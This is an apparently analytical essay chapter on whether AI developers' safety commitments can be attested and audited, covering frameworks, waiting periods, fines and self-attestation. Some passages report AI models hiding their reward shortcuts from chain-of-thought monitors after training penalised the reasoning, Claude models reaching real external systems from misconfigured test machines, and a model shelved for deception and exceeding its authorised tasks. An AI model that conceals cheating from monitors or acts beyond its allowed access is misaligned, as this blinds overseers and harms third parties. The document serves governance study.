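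Experience in Sweden and Germany suggested that bidders would use a standstill period to challenge awards. Sweden introduced one in July 2002, and legal actions rose from about 1% of calls for tender in 2001 to 6.9% in 2004, according to the European Commission. Germany introduced one in February 2001, and its rate rose from 4.5% in 2000 to 6.35% in 2002. The Commission estimated that a rate of 7% across the fifteen older member states would mean about 4,800 more cases a year. If bidders kept winning a fifth to a third of their cases, review bodies would change 1,000 to 1,600 of those awards.

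The Commission rightly called these calculations "very crude". Other things may have changed in Sweden and Germany at the same time, some lawsuits may have been unfounded, and more cases do not prove that purchasers behaved better. The figures do show that there was demand for legal challenges, while attestation certificates never attracted similar demand.

Relying on bidders to enforce the rules also leaves gaps. Koskinen warned that ten calendar days could mean eight working days or fewer, which is little time for a foreign firm to file a complaint in an unfamiliar legal system. She also thought member states still had to address legal costs, slow courts and firms' fear of being blacklisted. If every losing bidder decides that a complaint would endanger its next contract, a breach goes unpunished even though several firms know about it.

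The directive did create one new voluntary statement. A purchaser that believes it may lawfully award a contract without competition can publish a notice of its intention and reasons, then wait at least ten days before signing. The contract is then exempt from being declared ineffective. In the amended 1992 directive, the article on the contents of this notice takes the place of the old attestation articles. Unlike the attestation sentence, the notice concerns a particular contract, and rivals can challenge it before the purchaser signs. It also benefits the purchaser, because a contract that a review body might later declare ineffective is a risk for both parties.

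## Turning safety commitments into statements that can be checked

An attestor at a European water company could look up the rules that bound the company in the national law gazette. The company hadn't written those rules, and the courts had the final say on what they meant. An auditor at a frontier AI developer will find several texts that could serve as a standard, and the developer wrote the most detailed ones. The auditors may also start work before the standard is ready. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but their control standards are not due until January.

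### Who wrote the rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) pairs levels of dangerous capability with safeguards and commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees the policy and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

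OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. When publishing it in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for handling the most serious risks. The two documents can define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the newer document and presents material ones to two boards "for oversight", though the text doesn't specify who gives final approval. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its Astra model had come close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

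Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. The company sets "critical capability levels" for its models and plans safeguards for each.

California's SB 53 gives such documents legal force. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, comply with it, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to the Californian law.

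A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must write a framework and keep it up to date with the state of the art. It must also report to the European Commission's AI Office on how it assessed each covered model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

| Text | Who wrote it | Who may change it | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
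| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Anthropic's board | Voluntary |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | OpenAI | Voluntary, with a rewrite announced in August |
| Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and public summary of its EU framework |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Company policy |
| SB 53 | California's legislature | The legislature | In force since January 2026 |
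| RAISE Act | New York's legislature | The legislature | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Independent experts, whose work the AI Office organised | The AI Office can organise a revision | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act |

An attestation has to name the document and version it covers. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of Californian law. A customer who reads only that Anthropic "complied with its safety framework" therefore can't tell which promises the signer checked.

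The laws also leave the most important choices to the developer. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code all require a company to say how it decides that a risk is too high, but none of them sets a common limit. A water company with the same freedom could obtain a truthful certificate every year even if it exempted contracts below €50 million from advertising, defined "emergency" for itself, and raised the limit to €80 million before its next big purchase.

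There are good reasons to let developers write much of the standard. They know their models best, and a legislature could hardly keep up with changes in the tests. In 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped having its board approve evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. Publishing the standard also limits what a company can do quietly. Anthropic keeps earlier versions online with the changes marked, so an auditor can establish which wording applied on a given day, but nobody outside the company can stop it from changing the wording.

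### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to apply regardless of what its competitors do. It separately recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

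Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

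Governments had moved slowly too, and some of the safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

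These reasons are candid, and a promise that a company expects to break is of little use. But the episode is troubling for readers of attestations, because an auditor could truthfully have signed "Anthropic complied with its Responsible Scaling Policy" in both January and March 2026, even though the policy's central promise was removed in between.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is weaker than the old one but easier to check. The old policy never gave a figure for "acceptable levels". Version 3.4 sets numbers that an auditor can check. Anthropic must publish each risk report no more than 30 days after the date it covers and share a fully unredacted copy with at least 200 employees.

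Smaller revisions can also change the result of an examination. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 and narrowed the security part of that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said that only a few employees could steal a model and that they did not significantly affect the risk. That may well be right, but a company with poor defences against its own staff could have failed under the April text and passed under the May one.

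The July 2026 revision changed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the new wording, AI tools could speed up research dramatically without the company crossing the threshold, as long as other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to put into words.

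### Arguments over what a framework means

OpenAI faced the problem of interpretation in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of breaking SB 53 by releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards on such models in case they deceive their developers or sabotage their work. The group said OpenAI had not implemented those safeguards.

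OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, though critics thought it was clear enough. The company said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. It said its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and it was confident it had complied with the law.

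An auditor would have attested compliance under OpenAI's reading but not under the critics'. More testing wouldn't have settled the matter, because the two sides disagreed about what the sentence required.

Google faced a comparable complaint a year earlier, although it concerned the company's public promises more than its framework. In 2023 Google had told the White House that it would publish safety reports for "all new significant model public releases". In March 2025 it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing one. The head of product for Gemini called the release "experimental", and a report followed in mid-April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments. Google's 2023 promise didn't define "release", though most people would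 probably call a model released if anyone can use it.

Developers could avoid some of these disputes by publishing their interpretations before a release. If a clause still has two reasonable meanings, the auditor should apply the stricter one. Similarly, courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it.

### Fourteen days, word by word

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced a commitment that looks much easier to check. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a waiting period required by law before developers use a new model to improve later ones, and promised that Anthropic would try a short version. Each time Anthropic has trained a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström,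 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

The promise is an experiment, and Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time. But on 2 December Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current, so the standard is still a sentence in an essay, with no procedure governing changes to it. Anthropic would have to put it in a dated document before anybody could attest to compliance.

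The first difficulty is deciding which models the wait applies to. "The frontier" could mean the best model in the world or the best that Anthropic has built. Under the first meaning, a new Claude could be much stronger than every earlier Claude and still be exempt because a rival's model is better. Training also produces saved copies of a model, known as checkpoints, which researchers can use long before the final version is ready. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes covering a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This addresses early use of checkpoints, but someone must still judge what counts as "substantially", and Anthropic's experience with thresholds suggests that this would be hard. It would be safer to cover every new model unless the company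 can show that it is no stronger than one that has already completed the wait.

The start of the wait is just as unclear. Developers usually train a model in stages, first on a huge body of text and then on more specialised tasks. Suppose the first stage ends on 1 March and the second on 20 March. If Anthropic counts from the end of the first stage, the wait ends on 15 March, before the model is finished, and delays nothing. If it counts from 20 March, a literal reader could say that researchers were allowed to use the checkpoints until then, because the clause covers only the days after training.

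In the LessWrong proposal, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the exact weights, and timing starts when the auditor receives it. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the developer can't later substitute another model. However, the hash proves only that the weights existed when the auditor received it. Researchers could have used the model before then, so the ban also has to cover the time before filing. A compressed copy that takes less compute to run has a different hash, so the developer would have to register it separately.

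"Use" is the hardest term to define, because Amodei's clause depends on the purpose of the research. The clause clearly forbids asking the new model to write training code for its successor, and clearly allows testing whether it can help make a weapon. But a safety team might ask it to find errors in a training program, and the corrections might make the next model both safer and more capable. A log wouldn't show an auditor which result the team intended. The LessWrong proposal allows only safety testing during the wait, although continuing to train the checkpoint itself doesn't count as use. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's promise, since it would stop an accountant from using the new model on a spreadsheet, but an auditor can check who had access.

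Amodei's clause, as Häggström quotes it, contains no exceptions. It should probably have one for emergencies, such as when another model is already causing damage and only the new model can counter it. Under the LessWrong proposal, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with one specific incident, and a public or standards body would then confirm or revoke the decision. The developer has to write the exception down beforehand, because otherwise it can call any inconvenient deadline an emergency.

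A version that an auditor could check might look like this:

| Term | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Every checkpoint from a new training run, and every altered copy, unless it scores no higher than a model that has already waited, on tests that Anthropic named before the run |
| Start | The moment the auditor receives the checkpoint's hash |
| Length | 336 hours, with the same ban before the start |
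| Use | Any request from an account that isn't on the safety-testing list, and any transfer of the model's output into work on future models |
| Exception | One named checkpoint for one named incident, with the auditor's written approval beforehand |
| Record | Hash receipts, test scores, the list of accounts and every change to it, complete logs of requests and transfers, and any approvals |

Suppose an auditor receives the hash at 09:00 on 1 March 2027, so the wait ends at 09:00 on 15 March. The logs show thousands of requests from safety testers and one, on 9 March, from an engineer who wanted the model to speed up a training program. Anthropic has broken the commitment, however small the benefit. The auditor could not truthfully answer with an unqualified "yes", but could still sign a useful statement that no account outside the list used the model during those 336 hours, except for the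 request on 9 March.

The logs must also be complete. If somebody runs a copy of the model on a machine that keeps no log, the logs will not show it. The auditor could compare the computing time that Anthropic's chips used with the time that the logged work should have taken, and ask about any gap. Anthropic has published a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and having AI search them for problems. Such records would make the 14-day promise much easier to check.

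Even a perfect record wouldn't show that two weeks is long enough. Häggström, a mathematician, finds the wait absurdly short. He calculates that if humans could no longer stop AI after six more generations of models, the waits would add 84 days. The forecaster Eli Lifland is more positive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, Lifland estimates a delay of about two months to automated research, generously assuming that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A company that defined the wait to cover only its big releases would presumably achieve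 a shorter delay.

### Safeguards that somebody has to call adequate

No set of definitions can turn "adequate safeguards" into a statement that can be checked. An auditor can establish that a filter existed on 1 March, who tested it and how often attackers got past it. Whether one success in 10,000 attempts is good enough depends on how many people will try, what they could do with the model's answer and how much risk the public should bear. Two competent, honest auditors could therefore see the same records and disagree about whether the safeguards were adequate.

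Frameworks contain many clauses of this kind. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI sets the limit and measures the risk itself, so only its own records could prove a breach, by showing that it released a model despite thinking the risk unacceptable.

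OpenAI's classification of its model Astra depended on such a judgement. The company first thought that Astra might reach the critical level of cyber capability. On 1 September 2026, after more tests, it said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model had reached that level and so needed stronger safeguards. An auditor could attest that OpenAI made this decision, when it made it and which tests it used. But an auditor could have given the same kind of attestation if OpenAI had instead decided that Astra fell just short, and the paperwork might have looked just as good.

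Dropping judgement clauses from frameworks because they are hard to check would be a mistake. A developer could promise to run 500 tests before every release, and an auditor could count them, but they would protect nobody if they were easy. Anthropic's early policy required the company to devote a set share of computing power to drawing out a model's abilities. It later replaced such rules with broader ones because new research can make specific methods obsolete. The broader rules were probably better for safety but harder to check.

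An opinion on adequacy can still be useful if readers can see how the auditor reached it. The auditor should name the threats considered, the evidence used and the level of risk treated as acceptable, and say what would change the conclusion. OpenAI already promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. An auditor can check whether this record exists and give an opinion on whether it is convincing.

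Safety cases could give such opinions a firmer basis. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and said that the company was working on a framework to codify the practice. It also acknowledged that making them as rigorous as they are in those industries would be difficult.

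### What an attestor can sign

An attestor can vouch for an act as a fact if the act is complete, the commitment defines it, and it leaves a record that the company can't easily rewrite. For example, an attestor can confirm whether OpenAI published the changes to its framework within 30 days, or whether Anthropic gave the risk report to its outside reviewer within a week of sending it to the board. An attestor could vouch for compliance with the 14-day wait in the same way, once somebody has written the definitions.

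Some commitments need to be split into parts an auditor can check and parts that are matters of opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. An auditor could confirm the dates and count the flaws each side found. But the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which depends on how many minor flaws equal one serious one. That part can only be an opinion, and so far the opinion is Anthropic's own.

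An attestor can't sign off on some other clauses as written. OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts, so it complies with its framework whether or not it asks anyone. Anthropic will "strive" to advance its recommendations for the industry, and any effort at all could count as striving. An auditor can't check promises about the future until the time comes. Nor could an auditor vouch for OpenAI's "27/7/365" response to security incidents until the company corrects "27" to "24".

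Anthropic's most demanding remaining promises are hard to check because they depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. Even with full access to Anthropic's internal records, an auditor could not tell whether either condition held, because that depends on other companies' confidential plans. The auditor could report only what Anthropic believed about its rivals and on what evidence. If Anthropic wrongly believed that a rival was close behind, it could continue development without breaking its promise.

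## When the developer signs for itself

Suppose Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer signs a statement that no account outside the safety-testing list used a new model during its 14-day wait. A customer learns something from the signature only if the officer would probably have refused to sign a false statement. That requires the officer to know what happened, outsiders to have a fair chance of discovering a false statement, and the penalty for making one to outweigh the gain.

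### How much a signature adds

Suppose 70 of 100 developers kept a promise and 30 broke it. All 70 sign a statement that they kept it. How much a customer learns from a signature depends on how many of the other 30 also sign.

| Promise-breakers who sign | Total signatures | Share of signed statements that are true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 100 | 70% |
| 15 | 85 | 82% |
| 3 | 73 | 96% |

If all 30 sign, a signature adds no information, because the customer already knew that 70% of developers had kept the promise. If only three sign, the customer can be fairly confident that a developer that signed kept its promise, and can be sure that one that didn't sign broke it.

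Punishment deters only people who know they are lying. If 15 of the 30 wrongly believe they kept the promise, they will sign however large the fine is, so no penalty can raise the share of true statements above 82%.

### What a false statement costs

A developer that cares only about money will tell the truth if

p × (F + L) > G

Here G is what the developer gains by lying instead of admitting the breach, and p is the chance that somebody detects and proves the lie. F is the fine for a proven lie, and L is everything else the developer then loses, such as customers.

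California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make false statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is at most $100,000. Suppose that admitting a breach would delay a release by a week and cost the developer $10 million. At that detection rate, a fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter the lie by itself, and $1 million would be too little even if every lie were detected. SB 53 counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, which is about $1 million every 18 hours.

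Most of the deterrent therefore has to come from the other losses, which in this example would have to exceed $99 million. A frontier developer could lose that much if a few big customers left or its investors sued, but the customers would have to hear about the lie and care enough to switch. The attorney general could also treat several false statements as separate violations, though ten of them would raise the expected fine to only $1 million.

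In real companies, officers have consciences and reputations, and colleagues who know the truth may object. The calculation shows only that the fine adds little to these motives for honesty.

A regulator can also lower the right-hand side of the inequality, the cost of admitting a breach. At a 10% chance of detection, reducing that cost by $1 million has the same effect as raising the fine by $10 million. This is a good argument for treating companies leniently when they report themselves.

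SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exemption, careful officers might refuse to sign anything. But the exemption leaves honest mistakes unpunished, so something other than the fine has to prevent them.

### A form for software suppliers

The US government has tried supplier self-attestation on a large scale. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets federal purchasing policy, told agencies to collect statements from software companies about how they build their products. A common form followed in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form to attest that the company followed certain practices, such as protecting the systems on which it builds software.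 The form carried a warning that a wilfully false statement could be a crime.

The form had a great advantage over the European certificate because a company that could not sign it risked losing a customer. An agency that wanted to keep using the product then had to ask OMB for an extension, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

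The weak point was detecting false attestations, since the agency normally received a signature and no evidence. A presidential order of January 2025 would have had the government's cybersecurity agency check a sample of the attestations against evidence, and would have added the form to the federal purchasing rules. The Trump administration withdrew these plans, and Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in the industry took the change to the purchasing rules as a sign of disfavour. On 23 January 2026 OMB ended the government-wide requirement.

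OMB called the attestations "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" in a memo quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). It also complained that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware. Lipner, director of the industry body SAFECode, disagreed about the burden, writing in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that almost any company with a mature security programme would meet the requirements anyway. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework for secure software.

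If good companies could sign easily, the form was not much of a burden. But a careless company could sign just as easily if nobody checked, and no public study seems to have established whether companies that signed produced safer software. OMB was therefore right to call the process unproven, though it could have tested the forms before dropping them.

Agencies may still ask for an attestation if their own risk assessment supports it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). A supplier may therefore have to sign for one agency but not for another that buys the same product.

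### Defence contractors who scored themselves

The US defence department has moved in the opposite direction. Since the end of 2017 it has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information to meet 110 security requirements. At first, contractors assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported weaknesses at nine contractors, including failures to enforce strong passwords. Nine companies are too few to estimate how common the problem was, but the outside check found faults that had persisted under self-assessment.

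From late 2020, contractors had to give the department a score between −203 and 110. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not update its score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

The Justice Department pursued the case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive cannot avoid liability by choosing not to find out. The department has announced several settlements over cybersecurity promises.

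| Contractor | Year | Settlement | What the government alleged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | It misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules |
| Penn State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | It lacked required controls and misstated when it would have them |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | It reported a false score and lacked required controls |
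| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Raytheon used a non-compliant system for work on 29 contracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | It submitted a score for an environment that did not exist |

These are settlements of allegations, not findings of liability, and they don't show how many false scores went unnoticed. But whistleblowers started all five cases. The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of the money, usually between 15% and 30%, and the one in the Aerojet case received $2.61 million. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers at AI developers but offers them no reward. Adding one would probably raise the chance of detection more than any new reporting form, since employees are the people most likely to know that a signed statement is false.

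The defence department still decided that it wanted outside examiners. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began to appear in contracts in November 2025. The department scheduled the next phase for 10 November 2026, when many contractors with sensitive information would need a certificate from an independent assessor every three years. Companies that hold only less sensitive information can continue to assess themselves, and the department expected them to make up nearly two-thirds of those covered. A senior official at every company must also affirm each year that it still complies, so even companies certified by an outside assessor rely on self-attestation between assessments.

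### How AI developers have kept their promises

AI developers have made many public promises without facing anything like the False Claims Act. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on testing, security and transparency from leading AI companies, and sixteen had signed by the following year. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

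Those zeros may be unfair to some companies, because the scores measure public evidence. A developer that guarded its weights well but never described how would get the same score as one that left them unguarded, though customers would find the two equally hard to trust.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025, when researchers at SaferAI scored those frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, so a company could keep its promise by publishing a poor framework.

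The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google also broke its Seoul promises by publishing its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. According to Kahn and Nolan in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a governance expert called the report "meager".

The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger line. At Google DeepMind, OpenAI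 and xAI, the Index found that reassuring public messages did not match commercial conduct and lobbying, and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation, and the grades are expert judgements of overall safety, not a count of broken promises. Some of the evidence came from a survey that the companies filled in themselves. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. It also shows a gap in the inequality, because a company that withdraws a promise before breaking it has made no false statement and so faces no penalty.

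### When an honest signer is wrong

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs that a model is cheating. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Developers therefore try to avoid penalising the reasoning.

Google got this wrong in one training run when it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without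 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, that share was about the same at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. But a manager who looked only at the written reasoning could have attested that the model was cheating less, and the statement would have been false even though the records were genuine. A larger fine would not have prevented this, because the manager would have believed the statement.

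Anthropic has reported similar errors. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes how a technical fault exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training reward in about 8% of episodes. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) The same fault had affected two earlier models, and a separate fault had caused a smaller leak in one of them. Redwood speculates that someone who knew what to look for would probably have caught the larger fault by checking 100 random samples, which it estimates would take a few hours. It also notes that Anthropic relied little on written reasoning in its safety argument, and so may have taken less care here than elsewhere.

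A more serious mistake involved machines that Anthropic and an outside partner used for testing. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were misconfigured. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The incidents began in April 2026, and Anthropic found them in late July, after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

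If Anthropic had attested in June that its test machines were offline, neither the signer nor those two victims would have known the statement was false. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing both errors, and a company that discloses its errors gives readers some reason to believe its other statements. But Anthropic could disclose only what it had found, and it might not have looked if the competitor had kept quiet.

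### What internal audit would add

Somebody inside the company could look for such errors before an officer signs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to internal auditors. They would examine how the developer manages its risks and report directly to the board, so the managers they examine could not suppress a bad result. Internal audit is standard at banks and listed companies, but as of December 2025 there was little evidence that any kind of assurance at frontier developers covered compliance with their safety frameworks.

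Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels. The questions in the table are examples.

| Level | Question for the auditor | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Does the filter still block requests for help with a pathogen? | Quickly | High |
| System | Are the test machines really cut off from the internet? | Less quickly | Medium |
| Governance | Could an executive overrule the safety team without leaving a record? | Slowly | Low |

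Checking the model is the most direct way to assess the danger, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. Checking the system could have caught the badly configured test machines, and ordinary security auditors already have many of the skills needed. A developer with a small audit budget should probably start with the system, since one fault in a shared system can make many model tests misleading.

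Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit would examine most models only after their release. They suggest different schedules for different subjects, with automated checks running continuously where possible. They also favour an employed head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Employees can see secrets that a developer would not show to outsiders, while the specialists add skills and some independence from the company.

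The developer pays its internal auditors, so their work cannot turn a self-attestation into an independent one. Reporting to the board protects them from managers, but not from a board that also wants the release. They mainly help by making the signer better informed. Their written findings also make it much harder for an executive to claim ignorance later, which could tempt some executives to keep the audit team small.

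Several developers have now promised part of this. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They agreed to set up internal controls and give each board a committee that reads reports from internal and external auditors, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* points out, although the text leaves open turning its measures into law.

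### Why a developer should sign anyway

Self-attestation is fast because an officer who has followed the tests can sign on the day of a release, when an outside auditor may still be negotiating access. If a model or its safeguards change every few weeks, a prompt but imperfect statement from the developer can be more useful than an independent report on a version nobody uses any more.

Self-assessment is also cheaper. The defence department estimated that a three-year cycle would cost a small defence contractor that needs to meet the 110 requirements about $37,000 with self-assessment and $105,000 with an outside assessor. The difference would hardly matter to a frontier developer, but it might matter to a small company that builds products on somebody else's model.

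A signature also makes a particular person responsible. If a company only publishes a statement that it "takes safety seriously", everyone can assume that someone else checked. An officer who has to sign that the tests took place will want to see the results first, and can refuse to sign. This works best if the officer has access to all the records and can go to the board without permission. The signature would only provide someone to blame if a junior employee signed whatever the chief executive had already decided.

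A company can also bind itself through internal decisions that no outsider forces on it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a newspaper account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

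OpenAI's statement that the model failed is easier to believe than a statement that it passed, because admitting failure delayed a product. The decision is therefore good evidence that the company's internal gate can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the gate stops every model it should. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how close the models that passed came to failing, and whether OpenAI ever changed a test after seeing the result.

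### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

A signed statement also gives a court or regulator something definite to compare with the facts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about a product, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. A signed claim that test machines were offline could become evidence, because it is easier to disprove than a vague promise to be responsible.

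The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The inquiry began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It became public on 30 September, one day after the companies signed the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Investigators can compare the marketing material with the incident records to check whether what the companies told customers matched what their own staff knew.

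On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The article says that people at other AI companies received such demands too, but does not name them. The demands are not a finding that anyone broke the law.

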